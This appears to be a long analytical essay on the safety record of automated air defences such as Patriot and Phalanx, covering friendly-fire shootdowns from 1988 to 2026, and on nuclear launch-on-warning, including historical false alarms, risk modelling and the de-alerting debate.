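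An owner can reject readiness that has no benefit without knowing the accident rate. Waiting to plug in the Zuni's cable until the aircraft was on the catapult would have taken seconds and left the pilot just as able to attack the target. A missile crew practising in harbour or moving missiles during maintenance could also keep the missiles disconnected and lose very little. Airborne alert was a harder case because it made the bombers more likely to survive an attack, so its value depended on how likely an attack was.

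## The record of air defences that can fire by themselves

Some air defences have been able to choose and fire at targets without human intervention since the early 1980s. They have the longest record of any weapons that act at machine speed. That record includes interceptions that a slower weapon would probably have missed, and several friendly aircraft destroyed by mistake. A crew in a war zone usually has good reason to keep its missiles ready, so it cannot prevent such accidents just by disconnecting them.

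### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station for the crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the system for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes an engagement roughly as follows:

1. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile.
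2. The crew adds what it knows from other sources.
3. The crew judges whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow a shot.
4. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.
5. An operator can still abort the missile in flight.

The modes formally differ only at step 4, but automatic mode also weakens steps 2 and 3 because the computer does not wait for the crew to finish them. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement, while the computer handles the rest.

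An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer controlled most of the engagement. That was reasonable in a nuclear war, when the alternative was to let the warheads land and there was little else at that height to hit by mistake. Patriot, however, covers lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft fly.

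When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Early studies had found the software too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The mode stayed because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

The Army changed its mind because of ballistic missiles. From 1988, it upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ones, which arrive much faster than aircraft. Suppose a missile falls at 1,500 metres a second and the radar detects it 60 kilometres away, 40 seconds before it lands. If tracking takes 10 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 15, the crew has 15 seconds of decision slack. Several missiles may also arrive together. Hawley writes that such engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take a direct part in each one.

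Patriot crews first used automatic mode in combat against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Afterwards the Army was very confident in the system, although scientists who examined video of the engagements argued that Patriot had mostly missed. Hawley heard reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. In 1992, he wrote a paper warning of the dangers of automated air defence, but could not persuade the Army's developers to be more cautious.

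The 1991 war also showed that keeping a battery ready for too long can cause it to fail. On 25 February, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have stopped it did not fire. US government auditors traced the failure to a small rounding error in the system's timekeeping, which grew for as long as the computer stayed on and which a restart would have cleared. After about 100 hours, the error had reached a third of a second, and the radar was searching the wrong area for the Scud.

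### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's two airmen.

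The crew chose to fire but relied on the computer's classification. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had followed its rules for self-defence, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). US investigators also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

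The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world. The British board thought it should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's descent fitted the broad definition, and its IFF equipment had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the airmen no warning.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, in the Army's sense of a unit working on its own, and listed it as one of the causes. A fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

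The board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the crew performed well by those standards.

### The Navy F-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, but they still needed protection from ballistic missiles. Units therefore moved their launchers to standby and left the engagement software in automatic mode. The computer could still classify objects and select targets at full speed, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

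Relations between pilots and Patriot crews were already poor. In a separate incident, an American F-16 had fired on a Patriot radar, without hurting anyone. One F-16 pilot complained that Patriot crews had been "locking us up on a regular basis", according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. In his last email home, Navy pilot Nathan White named Patriot missiles as one of the main dangers of flying over Iraq (UPI, 2003).

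On 2 April, White was flying an F-18 back from a mission near Karbala when the Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later blamed electromagnetic interference. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, who was in charge of the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The computer already had a target and permission to fire, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the missile switched on its own seeker as it approached the false target's position, found White's aircraft there instead and destroyed it. White died, and Hawley doubts the launch crew knew what they had hit.

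In this account, the machine fired by itself after a person had unknowingly removed the last barrier to firing. US Central Command, which ran the war, published a different version. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the F-18 for a missile, and the centre then ordered two launches. Central Command's spokeswoman said nobody would face discipline, but Hawley writes that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the director for failing to stop the engagement.

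Both versions may describe the same order, since telling a battery in automatic mode to get ready amounts to telling it to fire. Hawley's account of how the launch happened is more convincing because his team read the investigation documents, and the published summary did not explain what had fooled the operators.

According to Central Command's summary, each report of the missile made the others seem more credible, until the operators were "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same threat. If interference had affected both batteries, their agreement was weak evidence of a real missile, because the interference could have caused both reports.

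### When standby is a safeguard

Standby is a safeguard only if taking a weapon off standby does not also order it to attack. A Patriot battery needs both a ready launcher and permission to fire. In semi-automatic mode, someone must bring a launcher out of standby and then someone must authorise the shot, whereas in automatic mode bringing up the launcher is the only human decision left. The launchers are in the same readiness state in both modes, so an officer who knows only that they are on standby cannot tell whether an order to bring one up could lead it to fire without further approval.

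The commanders' precaution added a barrier, but the order that removed it sounded like an order to prepare, which is what it would have been for a crew in semi-automatic mode under the old arrangement.

Software could remove this hazard by returning to semi-automatic mode whenever a launcher leaves standby. An operator would then have to select automatic mode again, which might take a few seconds. Or the display could show which targets the battery would fire at immediately and require one more keypress. A crew with 15 seconds to spare would probably have time for either. Using different words for "prepare" and "fire" would also help, as it would have on the Saratoga, and would add no delay.

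The same problem can arise in any weapon whose software keeps choosing targets while its launcher is inactive. A drone on standby might collect a list of targets for an hour and attack the first one as soon as its operator connects the weapon for a routine check. Clearing the list before connecting the weapon would prevent this.

### Hawley's case against relying on a human monitor

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine intercepted ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed the Tornado and the F-18, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). In 2004, Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom".

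Hawley concluded that people are very bad at monitoring automated systems. Operators who watch a system for hours without incident lose track of what it is doing. They notice abnormal events late, and then have to work out what is happening before they can decide whether to intervene. A crew with one minute to act may spend most of it catching up. Long periods of correct operation make the problem worse because they encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.

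The Army's training did little to counter this. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not cover the problem. Crews practised fixed drills and rarely had to judge confusing cases. The Army had also reduced crews' training and experience after 1991. According to Hawley, the Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training.

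Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. If so, a rule requiring a human on the loop may achieve little unless it also covers what that person knows and how much time they have to act. Patriot had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and in Hawley's experience developers considered it satisfied if someone was sitting at the console.

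Hawley had made much the same argument in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the accidents, so the explanation is not just hindsight. One of the Army's investigators told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened. But Hawley admits that specialists in this field can predict what kinds of mistakes people will make much better than how many they will make, or when. The two accidents therefore support Hawley's explanation, but they don't show how many lives better training would save.

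Better training was also hard to deliver. During preparations for a test of new Patriot software in 2005 and 2006, soldiers completed their training events without reaching the required performance (Hawley and Mares, 2007, *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*). A decade later, Hawley reported that tests still produced mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. By then the Army was teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but it still moved them to other jobs before they became really proficient.

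Immediately after the F-18's loss, commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art. Hawley writes that the Air Force also withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission. Getting that permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. The rule protected pilots but made Patriot nearly useless against the missiles it was there to stop. It did no harm only because Iraq happened to fire no more of them.

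Hawley would keep automatic firing but objects to using the same mode against missiles and when the sky is full of friendly aircraft. A large salvo of ballistic missiles may overwhelm operators who insist on checking each target, and trusting the computer too little is then as dangerous as trusting it too much.

### Phalanx

The Phalanx gun's firing decision is simpler than Patriot's. Its radar tracks an object's speed and direction, and its computer calculates whether the object could hit the ship. It has automatic and manual modes, and later versions also have a camera that an operator can use to aim at small boats. Phalanx does not use IFF, so a friendly aircraft cannot protect itself by sending the right reply.

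Known accidents with the Phalanx gun have mostly involved friendly forces close by. During an exercise off the US east coast in October 1989, the USS El Paso's Phalanx hit a target drone. As the drone fell towards the sea, the gun's computer still classed it as a threat and automatically fired again. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

In February 1991, Iraq fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of ships that included the battleship USS Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett. The Missouri launched chaff to confuse the missiles. The Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri without killing anyone. A British destroyer shot down the one Silkworm that threatened the ships. Each ship's defence worked roughly as designed, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the mistake they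 produced together.

The third accident was partly due to human error. In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising against a target towed by an American A-6 aircraft. An officer gave the order to fire too early, and the gun locked on to the aircraft instead of the target. Both airmen ejected and survived.

Three well-known accidents in more than 40 years is a small number for a gun that many navies use. This is partly because crews are cautious and often keep the Phalanx out of automatic mode when friendly forces are near, as the Stark's captain did. The gun's short range and short bursts also limit the damage it can do. Confirmed interceptions by Phalanx guns at sea are rare too. The best known is the USS Gravely's in 2024, when only five or six seconds were left and waiting for a person to approve the shot could have been fatal.

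### Two airliners

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, which connects its radars, computers and missiles and can fire automatically in some settings. The crew was not using those settings, and the captain, Will Rogers, chose to fire.

The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. An operator picked up a military IFF reply, probably from another aircraft on the ground, and linked it to the airliner. Others then mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Crew members told Rogers it was descending towards the ship, although the Aegis data show it was climbing. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after hearing of a possible threat.

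The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat. Rogers, unlike him, was in a gun battle, and he knew what had happened to the Stark 14 months earlier, when its crew waited too long.

The computer caused the Tornado's loss by misclassifying it, but the Vincennes's computer had the correct altitude for Flight 655, and the crew misread or misreported it. A system that fired only at descending aircraft would not have fired at Flight 655, which was climbing, but it would also have failed to fire at an attacker that climbed first. According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy concluded after more than ten years of research that its Aegis crews needed deeper expertise, practice with ambiguous situations and training as teams. Better displays could help skilled operators but could not make up for a lack of skill.

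On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but had not closed its airspace to airliners.

Iran's investigators found that the crew had moved its Tor missile launcher and failed to realign it properly, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore seemed to be coming from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. The operator then fired without the required approval, and fired a second missile about 30 seconds later. An Iranian commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

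If Iran's account is right, a person chose to fire without authority, so the incident was an unauthorised activation as well as a misidentification. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, said Iran had left important questions unanswered, including why its commanders had not prevented the mistake.

The approval rule was only an instruction. A lock that opened on a signal from the command centre would have enforced it, but would also have disabled the launcher whenever communications failed, perhaps during a real attack. Closing the airspace would have been safer and would not have slowed the launcher. It would have kept airliners away from a frightened crew without relying on the crew to make better decisions.

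### The Super Hornet and USS Gettysburg

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed an aircraft after its two crew members ejected, and the other passed just behind a second aircraft. The Gettysburg's commanding officer chose to fire. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigators, who found that the decision was wrong given the information available and that people at several levels could have prevented it.

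The crew had mistaken the aircraft for anti-ship missiles, which were a plausible threat. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the carrier's group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around the time of the accident.

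Several sources of information had failed on the same night. The ship's IFF was faulty, and the people on watch did not know it. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The crew believed all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier, so it had little reason to doubt that those still flying were hostile.

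The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites as causes too little joint training, a lack of cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people failed to challenge a bad decision firmly enough.

A person who approves each shot can stop a mistake from being repeated only if they learn of the first mistake before deciding on the next shot. On the Gettysburg, the second launch came about a minute after the first, before anyone in charge had understood what was wrong. The crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. Air Force Times reports that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us," yet the officer overseeing the battle for the carrier's group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

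The Navy later found that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and by December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults. Because other ships had the same fault, replacing the Gettysburg's captain could not have corrected it. An automatic system with the same faulty inputs might have made the same mistake, and could have made it faster.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

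On 2 March 2026, two days after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), attributed the shootdowns to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested missiles fired from the ground.

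People familiar with the case later said that at least one Kuwaiti F-18 pilot was believed to have fired the missiles, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) also attributed the losses to Kuwaiti friendly fire. However, President Trump had said in March that Kuwaiti crews had used Patriot missiles, according to MEAWW's *Trump reveals US Patriot missiles downed 3 American F-15 jets over Kuwait*.

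*Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that three Iranian pilots later told state television that their raid on a US base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. The pilots had an obvious interest in taking credit. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses but does not name the weapon or who fired it.

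The case is therefore not yet evidence for or against automated air defence. If a fighter pilot fired, a person chose the targets. If a Patriot battery fired, investigators would need to establish which mode it was in and whether anyone approved the shots before comparing the case with those of 2003.

More is known about the shooter in a second case. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The pilot survived. The military has not yet published how the other aircraft chose its target or whether its weapon hit the F-16.

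### Why a count of mistakes is not enough

The two Patriot mistakes of 2003 made up 18% of the system's engagements, which suggests how much to trust a Patriot launch. There was only about one mistake for every 20,000 coalition sorties, which is closer to the risk that a pilot took on each flight.

The number of engagements omits some correct decisions. Patriot crews chose not to fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Including those would lower the share of mistakes from 2 in 11 to 2 in 17, or 12%. The numbers are also very small. If each engagement had carried the same independent risk of a mistake, 2 in 11 would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to about 52%.

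The nine interceptions are the best evidence for the value of machine speed. Hawley's account of ballistic-missile engagements implies that crews working step by step in semi-automatic mode would have missed at least some of the missiles. The public record does not give the mode and timing of each launch, so nobody outside the military can work out how many.

In 2016, the crews of the USS Mason and two other ships successfully defended themselves against Houthi cruise missiles. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *There Are No Benign Operations* describes this as an exception in the Navy's history of surprise attacks. The USS Stark's crew failed to defend their ship in 1987, and 37 sailors died. The Mason and the Stark would still score the same on a list of mistaken shots, since neither shot down a friendly aircraft.

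The best firing mode for an air defence battery depends on which other aircraft are in the sky. Suppose two batteries each face 100 missiles. One fires automatically, stops 90 and shoots down two friendly fighters. The other waits for approval, stops 60 and shoots down no friendly aircraft. The second battery has the better safety record, but it lets 30 more missiles through. If each missile that gets through kills one person on average, and each fighter carries two people, automatic firing causes 26 fewer deaths. If one of the two aircraft is instead an airliner with 200 people aboard, automatic firing causes 172 more deaths.

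Counting only successes is also misleading. After 1991, the Army trusted Patriot's automatic mode because it seemed to have stopped the Scuds, but the official scores did not include the close calls with friendly aircraft.

People chose to fire at the Tornado, both airliners and the Super Hornet, but that does not show that machines are safer. People authorise most air-defence shots, so they would make most of the mistakes even if they were more careful than computers. A fair comparison would count how often people and computers each had a chance to fire wrongly, in similar traffic and with similar warning, including every time an operator correctly overruled the computer.

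## The record of nuclear forces kept ready to launch

No country has launched a nuclear missile because of a false alarm, so evidence about the danger of keeping these missiles ready to launch comes mostly from false alarms that people recognised in time. The danger is greatest under launch on warning, the practice of firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands, because leaders then have only minutes to decide whether the alarm is false.

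### From detection to launch

A missile in a silo cannot evade an attack, so its owner can either risk losing it and retaliate with other weapons, or launch it before the enemy's warheads arrive. A 1968 US Strategic Air Command history, published in part by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested that launching on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote the option into the US nuclear war plan.

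*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) estimated how long each step of that process would take if Russia launched missiles at the United States. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who campaigned against launch on warning.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that this is an attack |
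| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers contact the president and available advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order, which includes unlock codes |
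| 20 to 22 | Launch crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal |
| 22 to 27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35 to 40 | US submarines begin launching, each firing one missile every 15 seconds |

The president therefore has about seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports a similar estimate of less than ten minutes. The radars provide the first evidence that does not come from the satellites, but they may not detect anything until minute 15. In that case, the president would have two minutes left after learning that radar had confirmed the satellite warning.

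Launch crews check only that an order is authentic, so they cannot protect against a president who has believed a false alarm. Higher command can also send crews a false message. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

Missiles on submarines take longer to launch than land-based ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives 12 minutes for submarine missiles and two for land-based ones, while Blair's timetable allows at least 15 minutes between sending the order and the first submarine launch. The delay matters little because an enemy cannot easily find and hit a submarine.

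An attack by submarine would leave much less time for the decision. A missile fired from near the US coast might land within 13 minutes. Blair allows ten minutes for detecting an attack and briefing the president and about five for sending the order and launching. These steps total about 15 minutes, without any time for the president to decide. Blair also expected Russian stealth cruise missiles fired from submarines to go undetected until they hit.

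*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study that Congress ordered, objects to describing the process as a fixed sequence that ends in a launch. A president can always decide not to fire, and several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. If only a few silos were under attack, hundreds of other missiles would survive. The pressure to launch would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, a scenario the study considers extremely unlikely.

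### How ready each country keeps its weapons

US silo missiles are normally in the ready state, able to launch within minutes of a valid order. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that about 2,100 warheads on ballistic missiles worldwide were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. US bombers have not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991, though they could return to it in a crisis.

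By default, US missiles are aimed at the open ocean, so one that launched by accident would probably not hit a city. Crews can change the targets quickly, so this precaution adds almost no delay. It would not prevent a deliberate launch on a false warning, because the crews would enter the real targets first.

Britain always has a submarine at sea with nuclear missiles aboard, but says that it would normally need several days' notice to fire them. This arrangement has lasted for more than 25 years, which shows that a nuclear force can be hard to destroy without being quick to launch. (Britain also has the protection of the American arsenal, so its experience may not apply to a country without a nuclear-armed ally.)

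Analysts generally believe that India and Pakistan store most of their warheads apart from the missiles, although this is difficult on a submarine. This separation makes an accidental launch much less likely. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, note that both countries concentrate their command centres near their political capitals. A leader who fears losing these centres may still feel pressure to act early.

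China also used to keep most of its warheads in storage, and it promises never to use nuclear weapons first. But the Pentagon said in its 2025 report on China's military that China had probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles and was working towards an "early warning counterstrike", which is much like launch on warning. According to that report, Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes. This would be about as fast as the American system in Blair's timetable.

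These figures come from a rival government, and a fast warning system does not prove that China would launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues observed in 2019 that China and Russia kept most of their mobile missiles and submarines in garrison or port, which suggests that neither expected a sudden American attack. Silo missiles, however, can be ready all the time without anyone seeing them move. If China does keep them ready, its crews will have to learn to recognise false alarms, as American and Soviet crews did over several decades.

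### Four false warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at several US command posts showed a large Soviet attack. Somebody had mistakenly fed a simulated attack into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft meant to carry the president during a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a missile. The error lasted about six minutes. Officials later moved testing to a separate site to keep practice data out of the live system.

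The next false alarm came on 3 June 1980. The warning system tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles. A faulty computer chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the screens showed nonexistent missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pentagon woke President Carter's national security adviser, according to Common Dreams (2016). Officers again checked the sensors and dismissed the warning within minutes, but they had not found the cause when the same thing happened three days later.

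Sunlight on clouds caused the alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed on 26 September 1983. This alarm was harder to check. Soviet ground radars had detected nothing, but real missiles would not have come within their range for perhaps another quarter of an hour. Petrov decided within minutes, and later described the decision as little better than a coin toss.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket off Norway that resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. The rocket was on its way to study the northern lights. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on, apparently for the first time in an emergency. After several minutes, the radar track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

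In the two American cases, people found the error by checking the sensors instead of relying on the warning screens. Petrov relied on judgement, and the Russians in 1995 waited for a better track. All four checks took time, and the 1979 error lasted six minutes. In Blair's timetable, officers contact the president between minutes 4 and 9, so a president might hear of a similar alarm before anyone knew it was false.

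Chambers and colleagues think the United States is extremely unlikely to launch a large nuclear strike when no real attack is under way. They point out that people caught every past false warning before a president had to decide whether to launch, and that the United States has since added safeguards. They worry more that a president might misunderstand an enemy's intentions during a war. They add that a third party could hack the warning system and insert a false attack, a danger that hardly existed in 1979.

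### Turning false alarms into yearly probabilities

No false alarm has caused a nuclear war, so nobody can calculate the risk by counting past wars. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) instead estimates each step on the path to war separately. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The inputs include how often false alarms occur, how likely a US-Russian crisis is and how likely leaders are to mistake an alarm for an attack.

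They treated events such as false alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that the events happen at random but at a steady average rate. If λ is the average number of mistaken launches per year, the chance of at least one in a given year is:

P = 1 − e^(−λ)

When λ is small, P is almost the same number.

In a simplified version with made-up figures, suppose an alarm reaches a national leader once every ten years, and the two countries are in a serious crisis 2% of the time. The leader would launch in response to 1 alarm in 10 during a crisis and 1 in 10,000 at other times.

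- Crisis: 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 a year
- Other times: 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year

About 95% of the risk comes from the 2% of the time spent in crisis. On these figures, ending launch on warning in peacetime but keeping it in crises would remove at most about 5% of the risk.

The result is also uncertain. If each of the three numbers in the crisis calculation could be three times too high or too low, the yearly risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 185 to 1 in 135,000. The historical record does little to narrow this range. Four serious alarms passed without a launch, but even if each had carried a 50% chance of causing one, the chance of no launch in all four would have been 1 in 16.

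Better data on lesser alarms would help, but governments have released little. When US warning crews see something suspicious, they hold conferences, bringing in more senior officials as the threat looks more serious. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives yearly counts of the lowest-level US conferences only for 1977 to 1983 and notes that there is little public data on the rest. It also assumes that the current systems and procedures have been in use since about 1975. If repairs after 1979 and 1980 made false alarms rarer, the old figures will overstate today's risk. New kinds of failure, such as hacking, would have the opposite effect.

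A model like this is more useful for comparing policies, because some errors affect both estimates. In the example above, halving the chance that a leader launches on an alarm nearly halves the risk whether alarms come every five years or every 50. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the model showed a lower risk of inadvertent war if countries kept their missile submarines farther from each other's coasts or lowered their alert level part of the time. The institute added that somebody would have to study how either step affects the risk of deliberate nuclear war before recommending it.

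### Whether to slow down the launch

De-alerting means adding steps or time before nuclear weapons can be launched. For example, a country could store warheads away from its missiles, or lock a switch that can be released only from inside the silo. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) argues that keeping weapons on high alert significantly raises the risk of an accidental, unauthorised or mistaken launch without appreciably improving national security.

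Chambers and colleagues reply that the two sides might race to restore their alert levels in a crisis. Suppose both countries need 24 hours to ready their missiles again. If one starts three hours before the other notices, it will be able to launch three hours before the other can. Each side therefore has a reason to start at the first sign of trouble, and the other may mistake its preparations for the start of an attack. A 2010 US government review of nuclear policy rejected lowering the alert level of silo missiles on similar grounds. Chambers and colleagues also warn that crews who rarely practise a quick launch would lose their skills and make more mistakes when they returned to alert.

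Retired American and Russian generals answered that there would be no race to restore alert. They argued that neither country would need to, because both already had enough forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate (Common Dreams, 2015). *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* makes the same argument about the United States, which has most of its deployed warheads on submarines.

The argument is strong because launching on warning mainly saves the missiles in their silos. Unlike a Phalanx gun, which may save its ship by firing in time, it does not shoot down any incoming warheads. If submarines can retaliate anyway, a president who waits during a real attack loses several hundred missiles, while one who launches on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. If starting that war would be 1,000 times as bad as losing the missiles, the president should launch only if more than 99.9% sure that the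 attack is real, and seven minutes is unlikely to be enough time to become that sure.

Chambers and colleagues agree that the US force is highly survivable. They defend prompt launch mainly because it helps deter an attack, since Russia could not be confident of destroying the silo missiles on the ground. So the disagreement is largely about whether this extra deterrence is worth the extra risk of a mistaken launch, and both are hard to measure.

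The generals' answer applies better to the United States than to Russia, which depends more on land-based missiles. Chambers and colleagues therefore doubt that Russia would agree to de-alert only those missiles. The United States could act alone, but Russia would still be able to launch on a false alarm. Keeping silo missiles on alert also does not prevent a race, because in a crisis both countries would already want to send more submarines to sea and the United States would want to disperse its bombers.

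A government could also give up launch on warning without changing its weapons, by deciding to retaliate only after nuclear explosions are confirmed. No missiles would need to return to alert, because none would be taken off it. But other countries could not verify this promise, and a frightened president could abandon it within seconds. A physical barrier to launch is harder to ignore, but it creates the problem of returning missiles to alert.

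Some of the study's proposals would help under either policy. It recommends preparing the president's advisers better, since they might otherwise first learn the procedures during an attack. It also recommends communications that could survive an attack, because a president who trusts the submarines but fears losing contact with them still has a reason to launch early.

### Perimeter and the idea of an American version

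In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, the system was normally inactive and leaders had to switch it on in a crisis. It then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions and checked whether communications with the military leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and communications had failed, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would send launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles.

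In this account, people make the final decision. The evidence for a human crew is stronger than the evidence for the fully automatic system that some writers have described. Russian commanders have since said that Perimeter still exists, without revealing how it works now.

The false satellite warning of 1983 would not have triggered Perimeter by itself, because there had been no explosions. Perimeter could even make a leader more patient, since someone unsure about a warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Once it was on, however, a fault that produced false signs of explosions and cut communications would leave the decision to a few isolated officers with very little information.

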